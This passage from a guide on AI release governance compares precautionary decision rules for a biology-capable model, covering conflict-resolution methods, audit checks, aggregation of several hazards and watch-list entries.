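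The company's methods do not all recommend the same option.

| Criterion | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin, the strictest precautionary rule | D | A lower worst case: if *u* can't exceed 800 and the safeguards work as planned, C and D tie |
| Minimax regret | C | The choice of futures: across the company's 25 futures it selects D |
| Info-gap analysis | C at a requirement of 20 | A requirement of 30, which selects B |
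| Reversibility | Any option except starting with A | A large benefit that delay would permanently destroy |
| If-then commitment | B may run, with no further steps until the score reaches 12.5 | A longer time to build safeguards, which lowers the trigger |

Such disagreements are common. McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics* (2018), applied several decision rules to three water-management problems and compared how the rules ranked each pair of options. Maximin and minimax regret agreed on 98% of pairs for flood prevention at Lake Como, Italy, but on only 46% for the water supply of Adelaide, Australia. Many of the Adelaide plans failed completely in the worst future, so maximin ranked them as equals even though they differed a great deal in other futures.

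McPhail and colleagues trace the disagreements to three choices within each rule: what it measures (results, regret or whether an option passes a threshold), which futures it includes, and how it combines them. The disagreements also depend on how much the options differ. If one option is much better in every future, most rules will favour it.

The company can therefore remove some of the conflict by using the same futures and options throughout. Across the 25 futures, maximin and minimax regret both select D. If the company adds the staged release, minimax regret selects that instead. Info-gap analysis still ranks C above B at a requirement of 20.

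Excluding A also removes a weakness in the info-gap analysis, which was that a low estimate of *u* could rank A above C. At a requirement of 20, C is more robust than B for any estimate of *u* below 400, because C meets the requirement wherever B does. So the specialists' estimate no longer affects the choice between them.

Further analysis will not settle the two remaining disagreements. Someone has to decide whether the release must yield 20 or 30, and whether any benefit justifies the possible losses.

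### Three ways to settle a conflict

A company can apply the tests in a fixed order. The biology company first removes A, because nobody could withdraw the weights. It then checks the trigger, which a score of 8 does not meet, so B and C remain. D fails the requirement of 20, and C is more robust than B, so the company starts with C. A fixed order is quick and predictable, but an early test can exclude a good option without anyone considering the benefit lost. For example, if *u* were only 10, A would yield 12 units a year more than B.

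The order of the tests can also determine the result. If maximin came first and selected a single option, the company would choose D and never run the other tests. The order should therefore start with tests that exclude options and end with one that ranks the rest. People can still game the tests by describing an option so that it passes. For example, a manager might call published weights "reversible" because the company can take down the download page.

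Under a veto, the company refuses any option that fails a test. This gives strong protection against a harm that one method detects and the others miss. But if an option fails a ranking test whenever it doesn't come first, the company must refuse all four options. A fails on reversibility, B and C fail under maximin, and D fails the requirement of 20. The company would probably then withhold the model by default, even though that option, D, also failed.

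Each added veto also makes it more likely that a sound option will be rejected. If each of five independent tests wrongly rejects a sound option one time in ten, together they reject it about 41% of the time. Opponents of a release can exploit this by adding tests, and supporters can weaken a test until it never rejects anything. A veto makes most sense for tests with a clear pass mark that the company set in advance, such as whether it can cut off access within five minutes.

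The third way is to let a named body decide and give its reasons. It can consider things the formula leaves out, such as the biologist's moral objection, and it can notice when two tests rely on the same doubtful assumption. But the meetings take scarce experts' time, and the body may decide similar cases differently. Managers can influence the outcome by choosing the members or controlling what they read. The members can also agree on an answer first and find reasons for it afterwards.

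The EU Code requires companies to describe how they decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders and independent evaluators influenced the decision. That description need not include dissent, so a company can make it more useful by asking each member for a written view before the meeting and keeping those views with the entry.

The biology company should combine the three criteria. It should first rule out any option that fails on either reversibility or the trigger, because both have a clear pass mark. It should then rank the remaining options using the rule fixed in January. The risk committee can overrule the result, but it must say which step it rejects and why. Outside members should have to agree to any switch to a riskier option, because commercial pressure is likely to favour release.

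None of this helps if people choose the criterion after they see the verdicts. A manager who waits for all the results can justify B, C or D with a respectable method. The board should therefore fix the requirement, the criterion and the ranges in advance, and apply any looser rule only to future releases.

The biology company should still run the other methods. *How robust is a robust policy?* compares five measures of robustness on a European energy policy and argues that analysts should use more than one, because each emphasises something different. The company can do this and keep the benefit of a fixed rule, as long as one criterion determines the decision and the committee explains any important disagreement with the others.

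### What an auditor should check

An auditor can't judge the decision by whether an epidemic followed, but can find out whether the company followed its own rule and whether the entry describes what really happened. These checks are the most useful:

- **Dates.** Did the board fix the criterion before anyone saw the results? Emails and saved drafts are better evidence than the date on the form.
- **Calculations.** Can someone outside the team reproduce the result from the entry alone? The auditor should then vary the inputs. Here, raising the requirement from 20 to 27 is enough to put B ahead of C.
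- **Test records.** The EU Code requires companies to give the regulator at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An auditor should draw the samples personally, so that the company can't choose flattering ones.
- **Conditions.** Does access really end within five minutes? The auditor should watch an unannounced drill.
- **Dissent.** Do the people who disagreed think the entry describes their views fairly?
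- **Changes of method.** Which hazards left the numerical method, and what were the last estimates? If most of them left just after an estimate crossed the tolerability limit, the company is probably avoiding unwelcome numbers.
- **Expired entries.** Did the activity stop, or did someone extend the date afterwards?

The auditor must not report to the people who build or sell the model. The EU Code separates assurance from both managing and monitoring the risk, and directs the results to the board or another independent body. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for AI companies, suggests a useful penalty for weak scrutiny, which is that a company that can't find qualified outside evaluators must assume its assessment is less certain and use a larger safety margin.

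Whoever renews the entry should also ask whether the hazard still belongs outside the numerical method. RPC expects later reviews of a precautionary policy to thoroughly assess the original decision to invoke the principle, not only how well the policy worked.

### Several hazards in one model

The biology model presents more than one hazard, and the company could accept each one separately but still end up with an intolerable total risk. A risk matrix can't show this total. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard's warning that the matrix's ratings can't be added, so no number of "low" risks amounts to a "medium" one. Info-gap robustness scores can't be added or averaged either, so scores of 7 and 3 for two hazards don't give the release a score of 10 or 5.

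A common mistake is to count the same benefit in every entry. Suppose the company has one entry for epidemics and another for illegal drug-making, with open-weights harms of 300 and 200 a year. Option C yields a benefit of 40, lets through 5% of the possible misuse and must leave a net result of at least 20. The harms it lets through are therefore 15 and 10. If each entry counts the full benefit, the net results are 25 and 30, and both pass. Counting the benefit once against both harms leaves 15, so Option C fails.

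| Hazards included | Benefit | Harm let through | Net result | Meets the requirement of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics only | 40 | 15 | 25 | Yes |
| Drug-making only | 40 | 10 | 30 | Yes |
| Both | 40 | 25 | 15 | No |

Each entry passes separately, but the release fails. The company should therefore apply the requirement to the whole release and use the separate entries to work out which harm to reduce.

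It should also look for controls that several entries share. Both hazards here depend on the same identity checks. If those checks let through twice as much misuse as planned, the combined harm rises to 50 and the release loses 10 a year. Theft of the weights would be worse, because every entry that relies on the weights staying private would fail on the same day. Listing the entries by control would show which single failures could affect many of them.

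Ziosi and colleagues describe more formal methods, including weighted sums and methods that account for links between risks. Under another approach, an organisation accepts a new risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction in risk elsewhere. This may be fair when both risks involve the same kind of harm to the same people, but a reduction in a chatbot's mistakes about refunds would not justify a greater chance of an epidemic.

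They also find it unresolved whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. The EU Code seems to answer this for its signatories, who must find both each risk and the overall risk acceptable. The Code doesn't prescribe a method for judging the overall risk. METR's template mentions limiting the probability of an outcome, such as a yearly chance of no more than 10% that AI enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Such a limit covers every route to the outcome, but applying it requires a probability estimate, which isn't available for these hazards.

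Without probabilities, the company can group its entries by outcome and test all the hazards in a group against the same futures. If it can't measure hazards in the same units, as with epidemics and lost privacy, it should keep their results separate and have the committee consider them together. A combined score would hide how the company weighed one hazard against the other.

### When to hold an entry as a watch item

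Some entries are too vague for any criterion. A member of staff might write that "large numbers of AI agents trading with each other could cause serious instability". Before the company puts this aside, the owner should try to answer four questions:

1. Can anyone describe the steps from the activity to the harm?
2. Will anyone defend an estimate, or a range, for how large the harm could be?
3. Can anyone say how fast the harm would spread, or what would stop it?
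4. Is there something the company could observe before the harm became serious?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the company can start applying one of the criteria. If every answer is no, the company should hold the entry as a watch item, meaning it keeps looking but has not accepted the hazard. Nobody should cite a watch item as a reason to refuse a release or as evidence that the company has dealt with the hazard.

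A watch item still needs an owner, a budget and a date. For the trading agents, the owner might spend £20,000 on a simulation in which a thousand agents trade with one another, and report in three months. The EU Code also requires open-ended testing of models for unexpected behaviour, which may reveal a mechanism nobody had thought of.

The entry should leave the watch list as soon as someone can support a mechanism well enough for a precautionary test, or when a relevant near miss occurs. If two serious searches find nothing, the company can close the entry and keep a record of what it tried, but it can't close an entry that nobody has investigated.

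Managers may want to put hazards on the watch list that are merely awkward. The pathogen hazard does not belong there, because specialists can describe each step and propose a test for the model's part in it. An auditor should therefore ask someone outside the company the four questions, since that person may be able to answer one that the owner could not.
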